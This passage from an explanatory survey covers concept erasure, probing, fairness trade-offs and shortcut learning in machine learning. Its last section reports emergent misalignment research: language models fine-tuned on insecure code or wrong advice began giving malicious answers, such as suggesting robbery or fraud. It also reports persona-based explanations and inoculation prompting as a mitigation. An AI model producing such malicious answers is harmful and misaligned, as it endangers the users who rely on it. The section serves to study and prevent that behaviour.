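Erasure can also leave information that becomes visible once we know the right answer to the main task. Among the nurses in the table, the women are at 0.4 and the man is at 1.6. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this problem is unavoidable whenever the concept and the task are correlated. Suppose an erased representation gave no linear information about gender within either profession. All nurses would then have the same average m₁ regardless of gender, and all surgeons the same average m₀. The difference between women and men would be

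(0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀) − (0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀) = 0.6(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE makes this difference zero, which is possible only if m₁ = m₀, and then the averages no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons. A method that hides gender in the whole population must therefore either remove the linear information about profession or leave some information about gender within a profession. This probably helps explain why the gap in the biographies rose again, since Belrose and colleagues measured it within professions.

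He and colleagues tested LEACE on three large pretrained models' representations of 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. After erasure, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Classifiers that were not given the diagnosis were worse at detecting the tube than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, and that result by itself might suggest that erasure had worked.

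A proposed alternative to LEACE removes only the differences within each diagnosis. In the nurse and surgeon example, it moves every nurse to (1, 0.6) and every surgeon to (−1, −0.6), so gender can be predicted from the representation only as well as from profession. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost through LEACE, while the tube remained about as hard to detect within a diagnosis as it was after LEACE. Neither method's guarantee covers nonlinear classifiers, and both guarantees hold exactly only on the data used to calculate the projection.

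### Why probes mislead

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's representation. They can't safely infer from a probe's success that the model uses the concept, or from its failure that the concept is gone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, point out that a probe can use anything correlated with the concept, for example by guessing gender from profession.

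They also prove that a probe may mix in other features even when the concept's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose a represents profession and b represents gender. Most people are female nurses at (a, b) = (1, 1) or male surgeons at (−1, −1), and a few are female surgeons at (−1, 3) or male nurses at (1, −3). The sign of b identifies everyone's gender. But common training methods favour the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and the sign of a + b leaves a gap about 1.4 times as wide, so the probe will use profession as well.

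This matters because an older erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. Here the first deletion moves both the female nurses and the male surgeons to (0, 0), so no classifier can tell them apart. The male nurses move to (2, −2). A profession classifier that uses only the first number gave every nurse a score of 1 before the deletion. It now gives female nurses 0 and male nurses 2, so its output for nurses has come to depend on gender.

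Kumar and colleagues found both kinds of damage in experiments. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so using it would not help with the task, and then applied INLP. Removal should have made no difference, but when the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was negation, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words and the concept was sentence length. When number words and length matched in 80% of examples, INLP made the classifier more sensitive to length. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Stopping INLP at the first drop in accuracy could thus leave a classifier that relied on length more than the original did.

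In the same experiments, erasing a concept lowered the accuracy of classifiers that hadn't used it. This undermines a common test of whether a model uses a concept, in which researchers erase the concept and treat a loss of accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. LEACE does less damage to other features because it doesn't need a trained probe. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions of the representation, while INLP removed 360. But LEACE still can't avoid affecting features that are correlated with the concept, as the example of the nurses and surgeons shows.

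Adversarial training, which trains a network to do its main task while making a probe fail, has similar problems. If the main task agrees with the concept in 80% of examples, a probe can reach 80% accuracy through the task alone, even after perfect removal. The same accuracy is also possible when the network still uses the concept. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model's answers on the examples where the correlation fails. Their score is

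|1 − accuracy of the model / accuracy of a model that does not use the concept|

with both accuracies measured on those examples. A score of 0 means that the model does as well there as one that ignores the concept.

### Features that are needed but not sufficient

Sometimes a model should not ignore the concept. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in a pair of sentences. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves the review's sentiment unchanged. Removing "not" can make two contradictory sentences stop contradicting each other, so a person also needs the word to judge the pair. A model should still use the word, but it goes wrong if it answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

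Two probabilities describe the difference between the director's name and the word "not" as features. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the right answer. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different answer would produce the answer in question. Both are low for the director's name. For "not", necessity is high but sufficiency is low, because the effect of "not" depends on the other words.

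Balancing affects these features differently. Joshi and colleagues added two exclamation marks to some of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI, mostly those with the answer "neutral". They also studied word overlap, which correlates with the answer that the second sentence follows from the first. Overlap is often needed, since changing a shared word can change the answer, but "the actor paid the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor paid the actor". They measured how easily a probe could read each feature, using a score that is higher when the feature is easier to read. After balancing, the score for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for word overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6. (The exclamation marks did not vanish either. A probe could still detect them with 97.7% accuracy.)

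A probe may still detect a feature after balancing because other features in the model depend on it. For example, the representation of "not good" has to differ from that of "good", and a probe can use the difference to detect "not". Detecting "not" therefore does not show that balancing failed.

Erasing such a feature also removes the combinations that depend on it. When Joshi and colleagues used INLP to remove word overlap, accuracy fell sharply on the pairs where overlap was misleading, the ones the removal was supposed to help. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy.

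Large language models show the same problem. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several models. They started at the first layer because erasure in one layer changes the input to the next. They then measured each model's prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The error of the largest model, LLaMA 30B, rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62. A word's part of speech does not determine the next word, but the model predicted much worse without that information.

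### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A model trained not to rely on a feature may use another shortcut instead, even when the feature is irrelevant and the developers have labelled it correctly. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) measures this with a dataset called UrbanCars. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

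The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy drops when one or both of these clues point to the wrong answer. Each drop is relative to the model's accuracy on pictures with the same mix of clues as the training data.

| Method | Labels used | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
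| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

With labels for only one clue, each method made the models rely less on that clue and more on the other. This is probably because the object still predicts the type of car 95% of the time within each of the four groups defined by car and background, so relying more on it lowers the loss in all four. The models still did somewhat better than ordinary ones when both clues were wrong.

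Li and colleagues found another shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, from 76.1% to 49.4% and made it more likely to answer "carton".

Training a new last layer on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but after it, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30. That difference is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so 6 points is three pictures. Many of the other increases on ImageNet were also small.

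Larger models reduced some of these problems and worsened others. One model pretrained on 3.6 billion images lost 19.8 points on drawings and other unusual renditions of objects, compared with 50.4 for a standard model of the same design. But on mismatched backgrounds, the first model lost 10.4 points and the standard model lost 5.4. *MiMu* (2025) studies several shortcuts at once in transformers, the design behind most large models. It likewise finds that reliance varies between shortcuts and is weak for watermarks.

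Li and colleagues' own method did better on UrbanCars. It trains several versions of the model's last layer, each on pictures altered in a different way, and a separate classifier sets how much weight each version gets for a new picture. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points with the wrong background, 2.7 with the wrong object and 5.9 with both. The method does not need a label for every picture, but developers must know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

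Different shortcuts may also need different repairs inside a trained network. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that image classifiers can keep using a visual cue after its removal. On UrbanCars, it found backgrounds easier to correct for than objects, whose traces interact more with features of the car. The best layer for intervening also varied between datasets and network designs.

The number of groups grows quickly as developers add clues. Two types of car and two clues with two values each make eight groups, and ten such clues would make 2,048. In UrbanCars, both clues are wrong in 0.25% of the training pictures. With ten independent clues of the same strength, all ten would be wrong in about one picture in ten trillion, so a method that needs examples from every group would have none from the group where every clue is wrong.

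## What removal costs in accuracy and ability

Removing a correlation can make a model worse on average even when the removal works as planned. On Waterbirds, group DRO greatly improved accuracy in the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Such losses have several causes, some of which developers can avoid.

### Features that carry information of their own

Some unintended features tell a model things that the core features do not. In the small example from "Invariant Risk Minimization", X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is a consequence of it. In the environment where Y's noise has a variance σ² of 10, the best prediction from X₁ alone has an average squared error of 10. The best prediction from both features has an error of

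σ² / (σ² + 1) = 10/11, or about 0.91.

Dropping X₂ therefore makes the error 11 times as large in that environment. No method can prevent this, because X₁ doesn't contain the missing information. The loss is worth accepting if the model will be used where something else determines X₂. If the model stays in its original environment, dropping X₂ only makes it less accurate. The same is true of removing base-rate information from a pneumonia network that is used on only one ward.

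*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes a way to keep using unstable features. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, first learns to predict the answer from stable features. In a new environment with no right answers supplied, it uses those predictions as provisional answers to learn how the unstable features relate to the answer there.

The coloured digits show why this can work. In the test environment, shape gives the right answer 75% of the time, and colour gives it with some unknown probability q. The model can't observe q, but it can observe how often shape and colour point to the same answer. If the two make their errors independently, that happens with probability

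0.75q + 0.25(1 − q).

In the test environment, colour and shape agree 30% of the time, so q, the probability that colour matches the label, must be 0.1. A model that answers the opposite of what the colour suggests will therefore be right 90% of the time, while a model that uses only shape can't exceed 75%.

The paper proves that provisional answers give enough guidance if the stable and unstable features are independent among cases with the same right answer. Medical data may well violate this condition. If doctors insert chest tubes mostly when a collapsed lung is large and easy to see, the tube and the visible signs will agree more often than they would if they were independent, and the method will tend to overestimate how reliably the tube indicates a collapsed lung.

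### Groups with different base rates

Making predictions uncorrelated with a trait such as gender also reduces accuracy when the right answer is correlated with that trait. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) worked out the smallest error possible under demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give positive predictions to the same proportion of each group.

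Suppose that the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and that the classifier gives positive predictions to a proportion q of each. If q is below 0.5, the classifier must miss at least 0.5 − q of the people in group A. If q is above 0.2, it must wrongly select at least q − 0.2 of the people in group B. In general,

error in A ≥ |0.5 − q| and error in B ≥ |q − 0.2|.

These two distances add up to at least 0.3 for any q, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. With q at 0.35, even a classifier with access to every correct label would have to miss 150 of every 1,000 people in group A and wrongly select 150 of every 1,000 in group B. The argument depends only on the predictions, so it applies to every method of achieving parity.

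The bound rules out a perfect classifier, but an ordinary one may already make more errors than the bound requires. Zhao and Gordon tested this on 1994 census records by predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, so under exact parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.197. An ordinary network's error rates already added up to 0.275. Zhao and Gordon then used adversarial training to hide gender, varying the weight given to this goal.

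| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Closing most of the gap lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered it by another 3.5 points and hardly narrowed the gap further.

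An "error" here is any disagreement with the recorded answer, so a hiring model that stopped copying its recruiters' prejudice would also count as less accurate, though few people would call that a real loss.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that the conflict He and colleagues found in linear erasure applies to information of every kind. Some developers want a representation so free of group information that any model built on it will be fair, so it must hide the group both in the whole population and among people with the same outcome. Consider a yes-or-no decision based on such a representation. It has the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F in both groups, so a group with base rate p receives positive decisions at a rate of

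pT + (1 − p)F.

The difference between the groups is therefore (p_A − p_B)(T − F). If the base rates differ, it is zero only when T equals F, in which case the decision contains no information about the outcome.

If the group is only partly hidden, decisions can still carry some information about the outcome. If the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F are the same in both groups, and the rates of positive decisions may differ by at most 0.06, then T − F can be at most 0.06/0.3, or 0.2, when the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. With the COMPAS base rates of 0.51 and 0.39, the limit is 0.5.

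Matsui Smola and Smola also tested three established methods for making fair representations against this limit, using the 1994 census data, COMPAS and newer income data from California. Most of the results fell well below the limit, so the methods lost more information than necessary.

Requiring only equal error rates reduced accuracy much less. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, accuracy fell only for the group that was easier to predict. But this approach makes decisions fairer by setting a separate threshold for each group, so it needs to know each person's group, which is the trait the other methods try to remove.

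### How removal changes the way a model fills gaps

Removal can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information, as the example with balanced data showed. Khani and Liang explain why with a simpler case, which has two core features, z₁ and z₂. The right answer y and the spurious feature s are

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + a · z₂

for some number a. Since s depends only on z₁ and z₂, it adds nothing to them. The training data consist of a single case, z = (1, 0), for which s is 1 and y is 2. As before, training chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares:

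without s: prediction = 2z₁ (sum of squares 4)

with s: prediction = z₁ + s (sum of squares 2)

Replacing s by its definition turns the second prediction into 2z₁ + a · z₂. The training case contains no information about z₂, so neither model can learn from it that the true weight of z₂ is 2. The model without s gives z₂ a weight of 0, and the model with s in effect gives it a weight of a, which is closer to 2 if a lies between 0 and 4. Removing s therefore reduces accuracy in that range and improves it outside that range.

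For example, the right answer for the test input (1, 1) is 4. The model without s predicts 2 for every input, so its error here is 2.

| a | s | Prediction with s | Error with s | Effect of removing s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Helps |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Hurts |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Hurts |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | Helps |

The training case looks the same for every value of a, so a developer can't tell from it whether removal will help.

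With more core features, a spurious feature s can improve a model's estimates of some weights and worsen others. If the true weights are [2, 2, 2] and s has weights [1, 2, −2], a model trained with s on the single case (1, 0, 0) behaves as if its weights were [2, 2, −2]. Removing s then lowers accuracy for groups whose members differ mainly in the second feature and raises it for those whose members differ mainly in the third.

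Khani and Liang found similarly uneven effects in real data. They trained small networks on 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of pictures | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
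| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Removing the label lowered overall accuracy by one point. It greatly helped the small group for whom the correlation was misleading, but hurt the people for whom it held.

In a second experiment, on detecting toxic comments, the researchers replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a neutral token. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40. Part of this loss is hard to avoid, because some comments are toxic only when they refer to a particular group. Another part may not be a real loss, since the annotators had labelled even the sentence "username is gay" as toxic.

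If gaps in the data cause the loss, more data should reduce it. Khani and Liang confirmed this with pairs of handwritten digits. The task was to name the left digit, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. The difference between models with and without the right digit's label shrank as the training set grew.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose two spurious features both equal 1 in the only training case and y is 2, as before. The model gives each a weight of 2/3, but if we remove one, the weight of the other rises to 1. In the UrbanCars experiments, a similar shift happened because the remaining clue still predicted the answer. Here it happens because fitting the training data with small weights overall now requires a larger weight on the remaining feature. On CelebA, Khani and Liang counted an answer as robust only if it stayed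 correct whichever earrings label the model received. Removing hair colour widened the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy only slightly, from 15.4 to 16.8 points.

They propose robust self-training as a remedy. It needs additional examples without right answers, and has three steps:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature.
2. Use it to label the additional examples.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on both the original and the newly labelled examples.

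In the linear example, the new model learns 2z₁ + a · z₂ and makes the same predictions as the first model without needing s, so it would also make the same mistakes when a is 5. On CelebA, the result was better than this theory predicts. Overall accuracy recovered to 83.2%, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%.

### Useful defaults

Language models also need correlations to fill gaps in what people write. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite an estimate that text states only 12% of the information it conveys, and readers supply the rest. In 2022, when they wrote, the sensible default answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, but the answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. A model that had learned no default would have no answer when the context was missing.

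Common sense also relies on correlations that sometimes fail. If a statue doesn't fit into a suitcase, the statue is probably too large, although the suitcase might have several small compartments. An elephant is normally taller than a zebra, but someone could write a story about a giant zebra. Under a strict enough definition, such exceptions make the correlations spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing them out of the training data would remove knowledge that other researchers are working hard to add.

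They give no experiment in which balancing destroyed common sense. Like their XOR argument, this argument is a reason not to remove every such correlation, but it doesn't rule out removing selected ones.

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models abstain or ask for more information, as an alternative to removing correlations. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't show whether the writer liked the film. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the most influential words. It had only two possible labels, so it could not label the sentence as unclear. Schwartz and Stanovsky expect that a model allowed to abstain would rely less on such words, but they did not test this. Requests for more information can also be unwelcome, since most people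 who ask who the president is do not want to be asked which year they mean.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Some useful features are invisible to people. Researchers discovered them through adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In a well-known example, a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for a person to notice.

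Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes often alter features that really do predict the answer. Let the answer y be 1 or −1. They call a feature f useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average remains above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each input:

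average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

To find out how much such features predict by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each of a set of ordinary photographs. They altered each photograph slightly until a network assigned it to that class, then labelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

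| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same wrong class for every picture of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will call real dogs cats. The networks in the last row still got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures right, when guessing would give 10%, so they must have learned something else that distinguishes the classes.

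The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, describes an objection to this experiment. The wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the second network may have just picked up what the first one had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that only non-robust features could have carried that information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't use such features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular network. The theory therefore doesn't explain all adversarial examples, but the invisible features can still be useful.

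Removing unintended correlations can make a model less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Networks trained on it resisted attacks better but, as Buckner notes, were less accurate on ordinary photographs. The trade-off isn't universal, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Selective removal may still be difficult, because *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, while others are independent artefacts of the dataset.

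Buckner thinks that some of these features may be artefacts, regular patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than noise or facts about the objects themselves. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed. Someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do. Buckner concludes that discarding non-robust features has drawbacks and using them naively is dangerous, so researchers need to learn where they come from. He also speculates that such patterns may partly explain the success of networks that predict the shapes of proteins.

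### Abilities nobody designed

Some unintended regularities are valuable abilities. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It can also perform a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Nobody programmed a procedure for this. Users and developers now depend on this by-product of training, so developers now intend their models to have it.

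Learning from a prompt can help a model avoid other unintended correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend it, and Joshi and colleagues suggest it, because a model that sees only a few examples of a task has little chance to learn the habits of the annotators who wrote them. It does not help with correlations the model learned in pretraining.

Trying to remove everything that developers did not ask for could destroy useful abilities, and the damage can be severe even when the target looks minor. Nobody tells a language model to represent parts of speech, but when Belrose and colleagues erased this information from LLaMA 30B, the model's prediction error more than tripled.

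### Removals that cost little

Removing race and gender from models' hiring decisions has reduced accuracy and ability much less. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) gave language models real résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when they added realistic details such as a company's name and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

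They then edited the internal representations of four models whose parameters are public. For race and for gender, they found the direction u along which the average representations of two groups differed, and the midpoint b between those averages. While the model ran, they changed every representation v to

v − (v · u − b) u

which sets its position along u to b. This reduced the difference in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using other data.

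To measure the cost, they used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss was negligible for two models and noticeable for one. The method of removal mattered a great deal. Setting the position along u to zero, instead of to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. If the averages are 7 and 5, for example, the midpoint of 6 is a normal value, but 0 may be far outside the range seen in training.

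One reason removal did little damage is that race and gender were unrelated to the candidates' qualifications, since the résumés were otherwise identical. Erasing word overlap, which is often needed to judge a pair of sentences, did far more damage. Belrose and colleagues' biographies fall between these cases, since gender was correlated with profession and erasing it lowered accuracy by two points.

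*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general language models with a model built specifically for hiring, and concluded that a well-designed model can excel in both fairness and accuracy, "refuting the notion that one must be sacrificed for the other". But comparing different models can't rule out a trade-off, because a model that is fairer and more accurate than the others may still lose accuracy if its developers make it even fairer. Zhao and Gordon's bound also still applies wherever base rates differ between groups and developers require equal rates of positive predictions.

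Karvonen and Marks tried to stop race and gender from influencing particular decisions, which is a narrower goal than removing every trace of them. They note that an edited model might still encode the stereotype that associates nurses with caregiving.

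## Keeping unwanted traits out when fine-tuning a language model

Karvonen and Marks edited models that had already learned the unwanted associations. Developers who fine-tune a model can instead try to stop it from learning an unwanted trait. This can be difficult because fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model much more than the examples seem to contain.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers containing code with hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

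Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and got the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect.

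Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared the effects of fine-tuning on secure and insecure code in four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 (least aligned) to 100 (most aligned).

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
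| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, though much less than insecure code did, so some of the damage to those models may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

Betley's team also ran a control that presented the same insecure code as teaching material. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code is therefore not enough to produce the effect, and its context must matter too.

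### A persona that comes with the task

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* treats emergent misalignment as a kind of shortcut learning. A persona is a character a language model can imitate, such as a teacher or a security engineer. Every answer in the insecure-code dataset does the task and also looks like the work of a malicious programmer, so this persona and the task are perfectly correlated in the data, even though people can write insecure code for other reasons.

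The paper describes a model's answers as a mixture over personas:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the personas the model can imitate. Suppose that a malicious persona gives a harmful answer to an everyday question half the time, and that the other personas never do. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0.1% to 20%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 10%, even though the training data contained no everyday questions. In the teaching version, fine-tuning makes a teacher more probable, which does no harm elsewhere.

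A narrower rule would also fit the data: write insecure code when asked for code, and otherwise behave as before. The data cannot rule out either rule, just as the red cubes and blue balls could not show whether shape or colour mattered. Training seems to favour the broad rule. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than the narrow one.

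Wang and colleagues also found evidence for personas inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many directions, some of which match recognisable concepts. Out of 2.1 million directions, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was active on text associated with what they call a "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o along this direction made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

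They also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a number and carries much less information than a written example, the researchers infer that training may be drawing on a representation the model already has. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this representation. They found features in four open-weight models that can increase or decrease misalignment, then searched a million web documents for text that activates them and found stories about villains and domination.

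### Other explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They took a model's internal representations of the training prompts before fine-tuning and averaged them to get a central point. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that point. After fine-tuning, prompts further from the centre drew less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. (The researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which tends to make such a correlation stronger.)

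The format of the data also mattered. When datasets such as the bad medical advice were rewritten as code, which looks less like an ordinary question, they caused about half as much misalignment as the conversational versions.

Li and colleagues tested the persona account directly by instructing four of the original models to be evil. If fine-tuning merely switched on an evil persona, the instructed models should behave like the fine-tuned ones. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning, but only −0.08 with the instruction. The correlations with the instruction ranged widely, from −0.66 to 0.69, and in one model the relationship was as strong as after fine-tuning. The result is evidence against a complete switch of persona, but it is compatible with the mixture formula, in which the probability of a persona can depend on the prompt.

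Another explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. Fine-tuning on even popular answers from an online chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though unpopular answers caused more. But forgetting can't explain everything, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

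Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples also damages a model's ability to keep personas apart. They asked models to answer a questionnaire on moral values as 100 different characters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Both this explanation and the persona account could be true, since a model might favour a malicious character and also become worse at portraying the others.

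Changing ordinary training settings does not seem to be enough to make a model learn the narrow task without the broad trait. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for the size of the training steps, and none taught a model to give bad financial advice equally well with clearly less misalignment. More targeted changes can work. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed a small set of parameters before fine-tuning, which reduced broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour.

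### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) call the general aim selective generalization. The training data show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and the model should learn only the wanted one. A method that prevents all learning would also keep the unwanted trait out, so a fair test has to measure both.

Two teams developed one such method at about the same time and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. It has four steps:

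1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait.
2. Add the instruction to the training prompts, but leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Use the finished model without the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the technique on short mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

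According to the researchers, the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising to the model. The usual loss for a single choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the choice in the training data. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering an English question in Spanish. The loss for that choice is 6.9, so training changes the parameters a lot to make Spanish more likely. If the instruction raises the chance to 90%, the loss is 0.1 and there is little left to learn about Spanish. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

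The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts of three datasets, and each finished model had much less broad misalignment but kept the narrow behaviour. One dataset expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers aren't harmful in themselves but had also caused emergent misalignment. The team suggest that the model still picks up a hint of malice in them.

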